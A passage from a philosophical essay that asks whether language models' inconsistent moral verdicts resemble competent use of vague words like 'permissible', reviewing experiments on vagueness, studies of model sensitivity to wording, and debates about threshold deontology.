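Neither group applied the words all the way along the series. Huang estimates that, with larger steps, about 46.5% of participants stopped after the third clear case. With smaller steps, the stopping points were more spread out, with about 27.5% stopping after the second clear case, 23% after the third and 32% after the borderline case. This spread fits the idea that several stopping places are permissible. However, each person did each task only once, so the figures show differences between people, not changes in one person's judgment.

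One of Huang's results is a problem for the view that whatever ordinary speakers do is competent use. In the small-step task about dark chocolate, 65% of participants selected the second-clearest piece and 75% selected the third-clearest. So at least two of the 20 selected the less clear piece but not the clearer one, even though they could see both. Huang suggests that they judged each piece in isolation. People can evidently produce reversals even on a simple visual task, and the multiple range theory does not make these reversals competent use, because no sensible range for "dark" includes the lighter piece and excludes the darker one.

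Other experiments ask about sentences instead of objects. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, described a woman somewhere between clearly rich and clearly non-rich to 174 Calgary undergraduates, and put a parallel question about "heavy" to another 176. Asked about the plain sentence that she was rich, or heavy, the students answered as follows:

| Answer | Students (of 350) |
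|---|---|
| Not true, but also not false | 104 |
| Partially true and partially false | 76 |
| False | 70 |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 42 |
| Both true and false | 30 |
| True | 28 |

Only 98 of the 350 students chose a plain "true" or "false". If competent speakers may classify a borderline case either way, most of these students preferred not to when they had other options. A question that allowed only yes or no would have hidden their reluctance.

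The same experiment bears on a popular explanation of why people accept the steps of a sorites argument. On this explanation, we reject "some number is the smallest that is enough" because we confuse it with the claim that some number is *definitely* the smallest. If people generally confused a vague word with its "definitely" version, the students would have given "Susan is rich" and "Susan is definitely rich" the same answer. Only 39% did, and only 24% did when the word was "heavy". Serchuk and colleagues point out that people might still confuse the two in more specific kinds of sentence.

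Serchuk and colleagues also warn against inferring a theory of vagueness from such data. Bonini and colleagues asked one group of Italian speakers for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and another group for the greatest height that makes it false. The averages were about 180 and 164 centimetres, and they took the gap as support for epistemicism. Serchuk and colleagues reply that the questions presuppose a sharp boundary and that nearly every theory can explain every possible result. Nearly every theory can also explain the varied stopping points in Huang's study. Raffman would say that the participants made different permissible choices, while an epistemicist would say that they guessed differently about a hidden line.

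### From "blue" to "permissible"

Even if people may call a patch either blue or green, it does not follow that a hospital may treat disclosure as either permissible or impermissible.

One difference is that a patch can be neither blue nor green. Raffman defines borderline cases using such pairs of words, so a borderline case lies between the two categories and belongs to neither. If "impermissible" means "not permissible", every act is one or the other, and no case is borderline on her definition. "Permissible" could still fit the multiple range theory, because Raffman holds that a word can be vague without having borderline cases in her sense. But people judging permissibility would not have the comfortable third answer that participants in her experiment could give.

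A moral realist has another reason to resist. In her 2017 paper, Raffman argues that colours are not physical or otherwise objective properties, because people's colour verdicts change when only the order of presentation changes. A parallel argument would conclude that permissibility isn't objective either. A realist who is sure that permissibility is objective can instead conclude that at least one of the conflicting verdicts is mistaken, or that neither is determinately correct. So treating moral flips as innocent requires taking a side on whether moral facts are independent of our judgements.

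Graff's account raises the question of whose interests count. Smith's purposes can determine how much coffee is enough because the coffee is for him, but the hospital's verdict affects the patient and the people at risk. If the line moved with the judge's interests, a director's fear of a lawsuit or wish to end a meeting could make disclosure impermissible. A defender of the account could count only morally relevant interests, but then a change of judge alone would no longer move the line.

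The most serious difficulty is that these theories describe a freedom in how we use words. Raffman's own legal examples illustrate this, including the question of how high a person's IQ must be to make him eligible for execution. A competent English speaker might be free to classify a borderline defendant either way, but it doesn't follow that a state may execute or spare him as it likes. Similarly, a patient whose record the hospital has opened could accept that the hospital used the word "permissible" properly and still complain that an equally proper use would have protected her.

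Someone who defends flipping can answer that the reasons for and against disclosure are so evenly balanced near the line that neither decision wrongs the patient. This may be true, but it is a moral claim about what the reasons allow, and neither colour experiments nor a theory of meaning can establish it. Without that claim, the permissive theories are a better defence of flips in what a language model says than of flips in what a hospital does on its advice.

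### How far the licence extends

Even if competent judges may go either way on some moral questions, they may do so only in cases where they could competently disagree. Raffman's view doesn't excuse someone who flips about sparing 1 person or about sparing 1,000, because every competent way of using the word agrees about those cases. A judge's own flips also can't establish that a case is borderline. If they could, every flip would be excused, and the two participants who passed over the darker chocolate would have made no mistake. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as disagreement among careful judges who know all the facts.

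An ethicist's verdicts must also be consistent within one conversation. She may permit disclosure for 18 people and then forbid it for 22, but only if she withdraws the first verdict. If the two verdicts come from separate conversations, they are consistent under the multiple range theory because they can belong to different ranges. Whether it is fair to treat two patients differently as a result is a separate moral question.

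Finally, a judge who relies on this freedom must leave her verdict open to correction. If 20 is only one of several permissible starting points, she cannot tell a colleague who starts at 22 that he is mistaken. After permitting disclosure for 20 people, she should also be ready to change her answer about 19, as Raffman's participants changed theirs about the previous patch. Wright similarly allows either verdict on a borderline case only if the speaker qualifies it suitably. Confident, unqualified verdicts of "permissible" in one conversation and "impermissible" in another do not meet this condition, because each presents an optional answer as the only correct one.

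## Whether language models' flips look like vagueness

Whether these theories excuse a language model depends on when and how it flips. Consider an ethicist who knows all the facts of the hospital series, reasons well and hesitates only because "permissible" is vague. Her verdicts should have four features:

1. Her flips cluster near the threshold. She may waver about 20 people, but not about 1 or 1,000.
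2. Her response curve rises steadily. An extra person never makes "permissible" less likely.
3. Irrelevant changes of wording matter little outside the borderline region. They might tip her verdict about 20 people, but not about 1,000.
4. Verdicts that she gives together cohere. She doesn't permit disclosure for 18 people and forbid it for 22 in the same conversation.

Someone's verdicts can have these features even when the standard isn't vague. The observer who guesses soldiers' heights by eye also hesitates mainly near 5'10", although that standard is exact. The absence of these features is more informative, because the vagueness of "permissible" cannot explain frequent flips in the case of 1 person.

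### Where flips cluster

The main evidence on clustering comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They gave these to four models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that more information was needed.

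These conflicts don't form a series, so nobody can measure how far each one is from a threshold. The study used the model's own wavering instead. For 200 conflicts, each model answered 15 times, and its normalised entropy measured how widely the answers spread:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. This is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A split of ten runs to five between two verdicts scores about 0.4.

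The study then edited the conflicts and checked whether the verdicts changed. When the entropy was about 0.05, the fitted probability of a flip was between 15% and 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was between 35% and 55%. So flips were more likely when a model was already uncertain. The strength of the link is less clear, because the abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 but the results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. Even a correlation of 0.71 would leave about half of the variation unexplained.

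In one of the conflicts, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. Reasonable people could take either view, so this is plausibly a borderline case. But 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which is not a small adjustment.

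The same conflicts also seem to be hard for different models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the reasoning that three models wrote before answering. When one model rechecked its conclusion about a conflict, the others rechecked theirs 85% of the time. The verdict was the same under all three ways of asking in only 38% of cases where the conflict prompted rechecking every time, compared with 76% where it never did.

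This supports the first prediction, but not strongly. Flips in one model's verdicts cannot show that a case is borderline. Agreement between models helps a little, but models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. The study would be better evidence about vagueness if careful human judges had independently sorted the conflicts into clear and borderline ones.

### When the wording decides

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compared several kinds of change that should not matter. Surface edits removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Other edits retold the conflict from a different point of view. The study also changed the way of asking, by requesting the explanation before the verdict, by moving the same instructions to the system message (the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions), or by giving no instructions at all. The verdicts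 changed at these rates:

| Model | Same text, three runs not all alike | Surface edit | Point of view | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
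| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Trivial surface edits seem to have a small effect of their own, at least on some models, though at first sight they do no more than asking again would. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first counts a conflict if any of three runs disagrees, while the surface column compares one new answer with the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a new answer differs from that majority at most two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. For GPT-4.1, asking again would therefore change at most 2.6% of verdicts, but surface edits changed 7.3%.

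Changing the point of view has a much larger effect, even when a model's verdict was otherwise steady. About 38% of the conflicts kept their verdict under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. This looks like a failure of the third prediction, but the point of view may be morally relevant, since a sensible reader may distrust a narrator's account of her own quarrel and trust a third-person report more. Two reviewers checked 100 edited conflicts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but this doesn't settle how far a reader should trust the narrator.

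Moving the same instructions to the system message changed 22.5% of verdicts, which is harder to justify. The sample overstates the rate somewhat because it drew equally from four types of verdict, including the unstable ones that blame both parties or neither. The 55% figure for no instructions is also hard to interpret, because another language model had to sort the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

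Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of wording and order from a model's leaning on the moral question. The study put 20 dilemmas about matters such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person for others to ten recent models. It tested the models in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning they request, and made 1.35 million calls in total.

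Applied to the hospital, the method begins with two questions in separate conversations, "Do you approve of disclosing the record?" and "Do you oppose disclosing the record?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours disclosure when it must say "yes" to do so, and p₋ the probability when it must say "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z is the model's leaning, from −1 (always against disclosure) to 1 (always for it), and b is the pull of the answer format. Suppose the model says "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and "no" to the second 80% of the time. Then z is 0.2 and b is −0.4. The model leans slightly towards disclosure but has a strong pull towards "no". A user who asked only the first question would think it was against disclosure.

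The pull towards "no" may come from the word itself or from its position. Huang therefore repeats both questions with the options reversed. Half the sum of the values of b for the two orders is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came last.

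A model may also tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Yes/no questions cannot isolate this tendency, because "yes" always affirms. Huang isolates it by labelling the answers A and B and varying which label stands for which answer. With these neutral labels, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull towards affirming of +0.42, although its b of −0.08 on the yes/no questions had suggested almost no bias. An evaluator who only swapped "approve" and "oppose" would have missed this pull.

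To find out which dilemmas are close for a given model, Huang also asks it to rate how acceptable each of the two courses of action is, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. The average rating of one course minus that of the other gives θ, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 a tie. The study then fits the two probabilities with the formula

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)).

This is the same S-shape as the invented hospital curve, with θ in place of the number of people. The parameter s sets how gradual the rise is, and m is how far the form of the question shifts the curve. When θ is between −m and m, the two forms make opposite verdicts more likely. For example, with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the probabilities at a tie are 88% and 12%, while at θ = 0.8 they differ by less than one percentage point.

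The results broadly follow this pattern. The forms agree on dilemmas where the model has a firm leaning and split near its tie, as the third prediction requires. But the offset for the answer word reaches about 0.4 in some configurations, so the choice of word decides the majority verdict across two fifths of the scale, which is very wide for a borderline region. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an offset of only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.09), although 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were near its tie. Every model was given the same dilemmas, so the dilemmas' vagueness cannot by itself explain why wording affects some models' verdicts and not others'.

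The fitted values of s also vary, from 0.03 to 0.95. At 0.03, a model goes from favouring a course 10% of the time to favouring it 90% of the time when θ rises by about 0.13. At 0.95, it would favour a course with the highest possible θ only 74% of the time, even if the wording did not sway it. Two runs would then disagree 38% of the time in the clearest possible case, which vagueness would not explain. Huang flags some of the fits as unreliable, so the extreme values should be treated with caution.

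### Whether the curve rises steadily

The curves in that study run across different dilemmas. They don't show what happens when one dilemma changes by small steps, and an S-shaped formula can't show a dip even if the data contain one. Testing the second prediction requires evidence on how verdicts change as the case for an act gets stronger.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one comparison, spelling out the benefit with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" made most models about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same change moved the answers by about 8 points.

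The direction is right, but the test has only two steps. The second version makes the benefit more prominent, while the actual consequences are meant to stay the same. As with the averages in the hospital example, an overall rise could also include falls in individual dilemmas.

The dose-response items in *OptimismBench* come closer to a series, although they concern probabilities. Each ladder of four items gives a model increasing evidence for or against an outcome, and the model's estimate, from 0 to 100, should move in the same direction throughout. A reversal is apparently a move in the wrong direction between two adjacent items. The 96 items would make 24 ladders with three adjacent pairs each, which would give the 72 pairs on which the benchmark reports its results. *OptimismBench* does not state how it counts ties or allows for random variation between runs.

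Random estimates would move in the wrong direction about half the time, so the five models' rates of around 30% in English are better than chance but still high. The three models tested in ten languages had rates from 26% to 47%. Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model rates two things as more likely together than one of them alone, and the same five models made that error in at most 10% of the English items. General inconsistency with probabilities therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Some ladders may instead contain a step that doesn't clearly strengthen the evidence, which would also explain why the five rates are so similar.

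An older experiment suggests that the wording of the steps matters. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), nine models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a stated amount of pain. The researchers varied the amount and ran each level 50 times.

When pain was given on a numerical scale from 1 to 10, three models mostly chose option 3 at low pain levels and mostly avoided it above a certain level. The switch was fairly sharp. In the fitted curves, the probability of choosing option 3 fell from 90% to 10% over about 1.6 points on the pain scale for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 3 points for Command R+.

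The other scale used words, from "extremely mild" to "extremely intense" and finally "excruciating". Command R+ again switched to avoiding pain, but at "excruciating" it went back to choosing 3. Claude 3 Opus never chose 3, but it refused to play in 78% of runs at "extremely intense" and in only 8% at "excruciating". Both models broke the trend at the only word on the scale that isn't a degree of "mild", "moderate" or "intense". They may not have ranked "excruciating" above "extremely intense". If so, their mistake was about the order of the steps, not about how to weigh pain against points.

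A follow-up, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026), repeated the game with only Google's Gemma-2-9B. The model avoided the painful option almost completely at every stated intensity of pain, so there was no switching point to study. A simple statistical method could still recover the stated intensity from the model's internal activity, so the flat response doesn't mean that the model failed to represent the difference. The paper also reports graded dose-response curves, but the dose is a direct adjustment to the model's internal activity, not the amount of pain in the question.

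This evidence doesn't establish whether moral response curves rise steadily. The clearest failures to do so come from probability estimates and from a verbal scale in a game about points, and in both cases the choice of steps may partly explain the failure. A count of people would avoid that problem because 22 is clearly more than 18.

### Verdicts given together and apart

The fourth prediction concerns verdicts within one conversation. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studied judge models, which are language models that check other models' replies against written rules. Six judges assessed 500 exchanges against a simplified version of the 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. In one condition, a judge received all the rules, gave a verdict on each, and then gave an overall verdict on whether the reply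 broke any. In the other, it received one rule per call.

Within a single call, the overall verdict almost always matched the verdicts on the individual rules. But it often conflicted with the verdicts from the separate calls. A judge might find no violation overall even though it had found one when it saw a single rule. This kind of mismatch occurred in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

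In one example, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the reply says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all the rules.

Part of the increase with more rules is arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate calls, the chance of at least one false report is about 2% with two rules and 44% with 57. This can't explain everything, because verdicts also shifted when Liao and colleagues compared them rule by rule. In each model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency when the other rules were present.

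This pattern partly resembles what the permissive theories allow, which is consistent verdicts within a conversation and different standards between conversations. The surrounding rules may also legitimately affect how a judge interprets each rule, as courts interpret one clause of a statute in light of the rest. But if the judges were only choosing among equally permissible standards, they should become stricter about as often as they become more lenient. The agreement within a call is also easy to achieve, because the verdicts on the individual rules are already in the text when the model gives its overall verdict, and it only has to check whether any of them is a "yes". Keeping the verdicts for 18 and 22 people in a consistent order would be a harder test.

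*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers were coherent across separate calls. It asked five models which of two briefly described wrongs was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, so comparing every pair took 21 questions. The study used six sets of descriptions, each in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. The models ran without reasoning, and the study read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

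The first test was whether a single ranking of the seven wrongs could agree with a model's answers at least half the time on every pair. A ranking did so in 36 of the 60 sets. With the minimum raised to 90%, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

The study also tested whether the answers could come from a mixture of rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each question. One would expect something close to this if several rankings of the wrongs were permissible and each was coherent. Suppose a model answering this way judges disloyalty worse than unfairness 90% of the time, and unfairness worse than disrespect 90% of the time. Then at least 80% of the rankings it draws must place the three in that order, so it will judge disloyalty worse than disrespect at least 80% of the time. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture.

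A set fails this test if even one combination of answers breaks the rule, and the wrongs may be hard to compare. Cycles among them are therefore less clearly mistaken than permitting disclosure for 18 people and forbidding it for 22. But that difficulty doesn't justify the effect of presentation order. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad when the order was swapped.

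Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a coherent ranking, and these rankings were similar. For three of the models, the pooled ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

### More reasoning and finer answers

If a case really is borderline, there is nothing for longer reasoning to discover, so flips that persist after it don't count against vagueness. But longer reasoning should remove the influence of printed order and of the words "yes" and "no", which have nothing to do with the case, and it removes only part of that influence.

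Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an overall flip rate of 19.4% in four models built to reason before answering, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B often rechecked its conclusions, and much of this rechecking went back and forth between alternatives without settling the matter. Sauter and Schirmer reported only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on.

The results for the newer models in Huang's study are more mixed. Substantial reasoning reduced the overall pull by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about 0.3 in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the word. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22 as the requested effort rose, while the yes/no contrast hardly changed. Requesting reasoning also does not guarantee that a model will produce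 it. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

Finer answer scales also help, because a yes/no question can turn a slight change of leaning into an opposite verdict, while on a scale from 0 to 100 the same change might only move the answer from 52 to 48. In Huang's study, ratings from equivalent questions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with yes/no pulls of up to about 0.9. So some flips that look like large changes are small differences magnified by the answer format. But a finer scale doesn't guarantee the right order, since the reversals in *OptimismBench* occurred on a 0-to-100 scale.

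Models can also answer in free text. Huang asked models to state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings.

A competent judge might prefer to withhold a verdict in a borderline case, as most of the Calgary students did. The models in Huang's study rarely did, but they were asked for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the story without instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict. Models can evidently withhold a verdict, but neither result shows that they do so mainly in borderline cases.

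### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives a language model a single moral case varied in small steps, so none directly tests the four predictions together. The hospital series would suit such a test well.

The question should state that the number of people is certain, that the breach of confidence is the same every time and that the hospital has no alternative. A short pilot would find the numbers at which a model's verdicts begin to change. The main test would then cover every number in that range and a few well outside it, such as 1 and 1,000. With 40 numbers, eight forms of the question and 200 runs of each, the test would take 64,000 calls, under a twentieth of the number in Huang's study. The eight forms would combine "approve" or "oppose", two printed orders and two ways of assigning the labels A and B. Comparing the results would show how far a change of wording moves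 the threshold, measured in number of people.

Even 200 runs leave some uncertainty. If the true curve matched the invented one from earlier, the probability of "permissible" would rise by about 24 points between 18 and 22 people, roughly five times the standard error of the difference. Between 20 and 21 people it would rise by only 6 points, so a small measured dip could easily be chance. The analysis should therefore test for falls over several steps, without assuming an S-shaped curve.

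A second part would put two or more numbers in the same conversation, in both orders. On the same curve, independent noise would produce about 29 reversals between 18 and 22 people in 200 conversations, while a single cut-off would produce none. Some conversations should run through the whole series upwards and others downwards, to show whether direction affects the verdicts. At the end, the model should have a chance to withdraw earlier answers, because the permissive theories require coherence only among the verdicts it has not withdrawn.

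Three comparisons would help to separate vagueness from other causes:

- **An exact threshold that takes some work.** Suppose a written rule permits disclosure only if it prevents more than 300 days of illness on average, and each person at risk has a 35% chance of being ill for 43 days. The threshold is 20 people, and nothing about it is vague. Flips near 20 would show how much clustering comes from ordinary difficulty.
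- **A series in which larger numbers count against the act.** In Dougherty's example of saving a friend while strangers die, "permissible" should become less likely as the number of strangers rises. A model that favours "permissible" for large numbers in both series is responding to the size of the number and not to its moral relevance.
- **A panel of careful people.** They would judge the same hospital cases, with "borderline" as an allowed answer. The range in which they disagree or decline to choose would provide evidence about the borderline region that doesn't depend on the model's own flips.

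The whole test should run with and without reasoning and record how much reasoning the model actually did. It should also be repeated with "borderline" as a third option for the model. The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Frequent flips at 1 or 1,000 people | General unreliability |
| Flips as common near the exact threshold as near the moral one | Ordinary difficulty may be enough to explain them |
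| A change of wording reverses verdicts well outside the panel's disputed range | Bias from the form of the question |
| Reversals within a conversation about as often as independent noise predicts | A fresh random judgement for each question |
| Flips between conversations, only in the disputed range, with few reversals within a conversation and few flips near the exact threshold | A competent use of a vague term |

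A model could show more than one of these patterns. For example, it might keep a steady cut-off within each conversation, while changing "approve" to "oppose" moves that cut-off by 15 people. If the panel's disputed range ran from 15 to 40 people, a move from 20 to 35 would stay within it, but a move from 35 to 50 would not.

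## How much is at stake at a moral threshold

A language model whose verdicts flip only in the panel's disputed range may be using "permissible" competently, but a hospital that follows those verdicts can still act impermissibly. How serious that is depends on how much changes morally at the threshold. Suppose it is permissible to disclose the patient's record to spare 20 people but no fewer, and the hospital discloses it to spare 19. The hospital may have made a trivial mistake or violated the patient's rights.

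### Prohibitions that give way

Threshold deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible once enough is at stake. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Larry Alexander discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who adopted the label in a 1989 article on torture. On Moore's view, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but torture becomes permissible or even mandatory if it would save enough people.

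The view appeals to people who find absolutism fanatical and consequentialism too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a simple version, with one fixed threshold for every prohibition, from a sliding-scale version, on which worse wrongs have higher thresholds. On the sliding scale, the hospital would have to spare more people to justify disclosing a psychiatric history than to justify disclosing a vaccination date.

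The phrase "permissible or even mandatory" suggests there may be two thresholds. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, proposes that an act is first forbidden, then optional, then required. For example, murdering one person might be optional if it saves between 50 and 100 people and required if it saves more. Within the optional range, both acting and refraining are clearly permissible, so the range is not a borderline region. If the hospital's case were in such a range, a model could recommend disclosure on one run and silence on the next without giving bad advice either time, but it would be mistaken if it called disclosure "impermissible".

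### Ellis's argument

Anthony Ellis argues in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992) that threshold deontologists cannot explain where their thresholds are. In his example, terrorists will kill some hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is not. For the hospital, the argument runs:

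1. There is some number of people at which disclosure stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Nothing justifies placing the change at that number instead of another.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims cannot all be true. Ellis defends the second by arguing that the two sides of the comparison have no common measure. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whereas the reason to save the hostages is entirely about results. He contrasts this with speeding to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Speed limits and the emergency drive are both meant to protect life and limb, so we have some idea how to weigh one against the other.

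He defends the fourth claim by pointing out that the deontologist says the act becomes right *because* enough is at stake. That explanation is empty if nothing makes one amount enough and another too little.

Some deontologists reply that a wise person can judge where the threshold lies. Ellis answers that judgement must be based on something, and that "weigh the wrong against the benefit" only restates the problem. Others say that the threshold is where it is for a reason unknown to us. Ellis finds this hard to believe, because nothing further we could learn about saving 27 people would explain why 27 are enough. An epistemicist could say that our use of the word "permissible" fixes the number. That would explain why the word's boundary falls where it does, but it would not give the patient a moral reason to accept it.

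The second claim is more doubtful. If the wrong and the benefit had no common measure, it would be puzzling that one person is clearly too few and a thousand are clearly enough. Those verdicts seem to rest on at least a rough comparison of the two. Ellis grants the deontologist the verdicts at the two ends of his series only for the sake of argument, but most people are more confident of those verdicts than of any theory about common measures.

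The hospital is also in a better position than Ellis's murderer. Confidentiality partly serves health, because patients who don't trust a hospital stay away. If each disclosure scared away enough patients to cause about 15 illnesses, the hospital would have a reason not to disclose the record when that would spare fewer than 15 people. But if the patient's privacy also matters for its own sake, this reasoning doesn't show how many more people the hospital would need to spare to justify disclosure.

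### Alexander's extra person

Alexander's best-known puzzle arises just below the threshold. Suppose torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages near a bomb, and he would reveal where they are if the police tortured his innocent mother. The police then lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. With 100 lives now at risk, they may torture the mother, and everyone else escapes unharmed. Even the man benefits, because the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

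A hospital with a threshold of 20 could do something similar. If 19 people are at risk, a doctor could expose one more person to the infection, and the hospital could then disclose the record and spare all 20.

Cook replies that luring the man is itself wrong, because it uses him as a means to torturing somebody else. A hundred lives are only just enough to justify the torture, so they cannot justify the luring as well, although a million lives might justify both. This seems right about the police, but the puzzle doesn't depend on anyone luring the man. If he had taken a wrong turn and ended up near the bomb, nobody would have wronged him, and torture to save him and the 99 hostages would still have become permissible.

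Alexander also imagines that the police begin with 100 hostages at risk and the terrorist releases one. Only 99 are left, so it seems the police must stop. Cook says they may continue, because the torture is a single process that will save 100 people in all. But the freed hostage is safe whatever the police do next, so his rescue is a strange reason to continue. A second police force that arrived at that moment and found 99 hostages would not be allowed to torture the mother.

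These puzzles assume an exact threshold, but making the threshold vague does not remove them. Suppose that the hospital's borderline region runs roughly from 10 people to 40. Exposing one more person then never turns a clearly impermissible disclosure into a clearly permissible one, but exposing 35 more could, by raising the number at risk from 8 to 43. The doctor would need to endanger more people than with an exact threshold, but the result would be no less strange.

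### Vague, arbitrary or both

The most popular answer to Ellis is that the threshold is vague. If so, no number marks the change from wrong to right, and the first of the four claims is false.

Ellis is willing to accept that the change is gradual. He suggests filling the gap between saving 56 people and saving 57 with a murder that saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he denies that this removes the arbitrariness, because someone who says the change happens roughly between 50 and 60 has to explain why it doesn't happen roughly between 7 and 20.

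Vagueness explains why nobody should expect a moral threshold to be an exact number, but it doesn't explain why the threshold falls in one range rather than another. One hospital might place the borderline region at 10 to 40 people, and another might place it at 1,000 to 4,000. Both thresholds are vague, so vagueness gives no reason to prefer either.

For colours, agreement among speakers answers both questions. We can't say exactly where red becomes orange, but we agree on the clear cases, and there is nothing more to being red than what that agreement settles. Ellis argues that agreement can't answer these questions in morality, because a person must be able to judge that her whole community is mistaken. If everyone chose 50 and nobody could say why, their agreement would be puzzling, but it wouldn't justify the choice.

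Cook thinks we would learn a great deal from agreement on a threshold, because it would reflect how people weigh the wrong against the benefit. He proposes to locate thresholds by appealing democratically to common moral intuitions, which people can revise as they learn and argue. Agreement may well be evidence that a threshold is in roughly the right place, especially if people have thought carefully about it. But a community that cared little about patients' privacy might agree on a threshold of two, and its patients could reasonably object.

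*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects the appeal to vagueness, in a debate about which beings matter morally. It calls a threshold arbitrary if we lack sufficient justification for its level, and vague if it is determinate whether some degrees are enough but indeterminate whether others are. A threshold can be both. The paper takes the voting age as the best case for the appeal to vagueness. Nearly everyone agrees that a voting age of 3 is too low and 30 too high, and we might narrow the range to the years between 16 and 21. Choosing 18 from that range would be arbitrary but acceptable.

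The paper makes two objections to treating moral status in the same way. First, the borderline region has boundaries too, and these are just as arbitrary. This objection is weaker than Ellis's, because defenders of vagueness usually deny that the region has exact edges, while Ellis needs only to claim that it could have been somewhere else. Second, the paper objects that the stakes are too high. It is fine to tell a child to play outside until it gets dark, but a great moral difference should not depend on a line that nobody can justify.

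Alexander's deeper suspicion is that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on how we understand a more basic issue for deontology. Vagueness doesn't answer this suspicion either, since an ad hoc threshold could be as vague as any other.

### How big is the step?

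One could make the threshold matter less instead of justifying its position, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* does. A being's moral status is, roughly, how much it matters morally for its own sake, and many philosophers base it on a capacity that comes in degrees, such as autonomy. Suppose full moral status requires at least 5 on a scale of autonomy, and a dolphin scores 4 and a three-year-old child 6. On what the paper calls the strong discontinuity view, the child's interests count far more than the dolphin's, or even override them completely.

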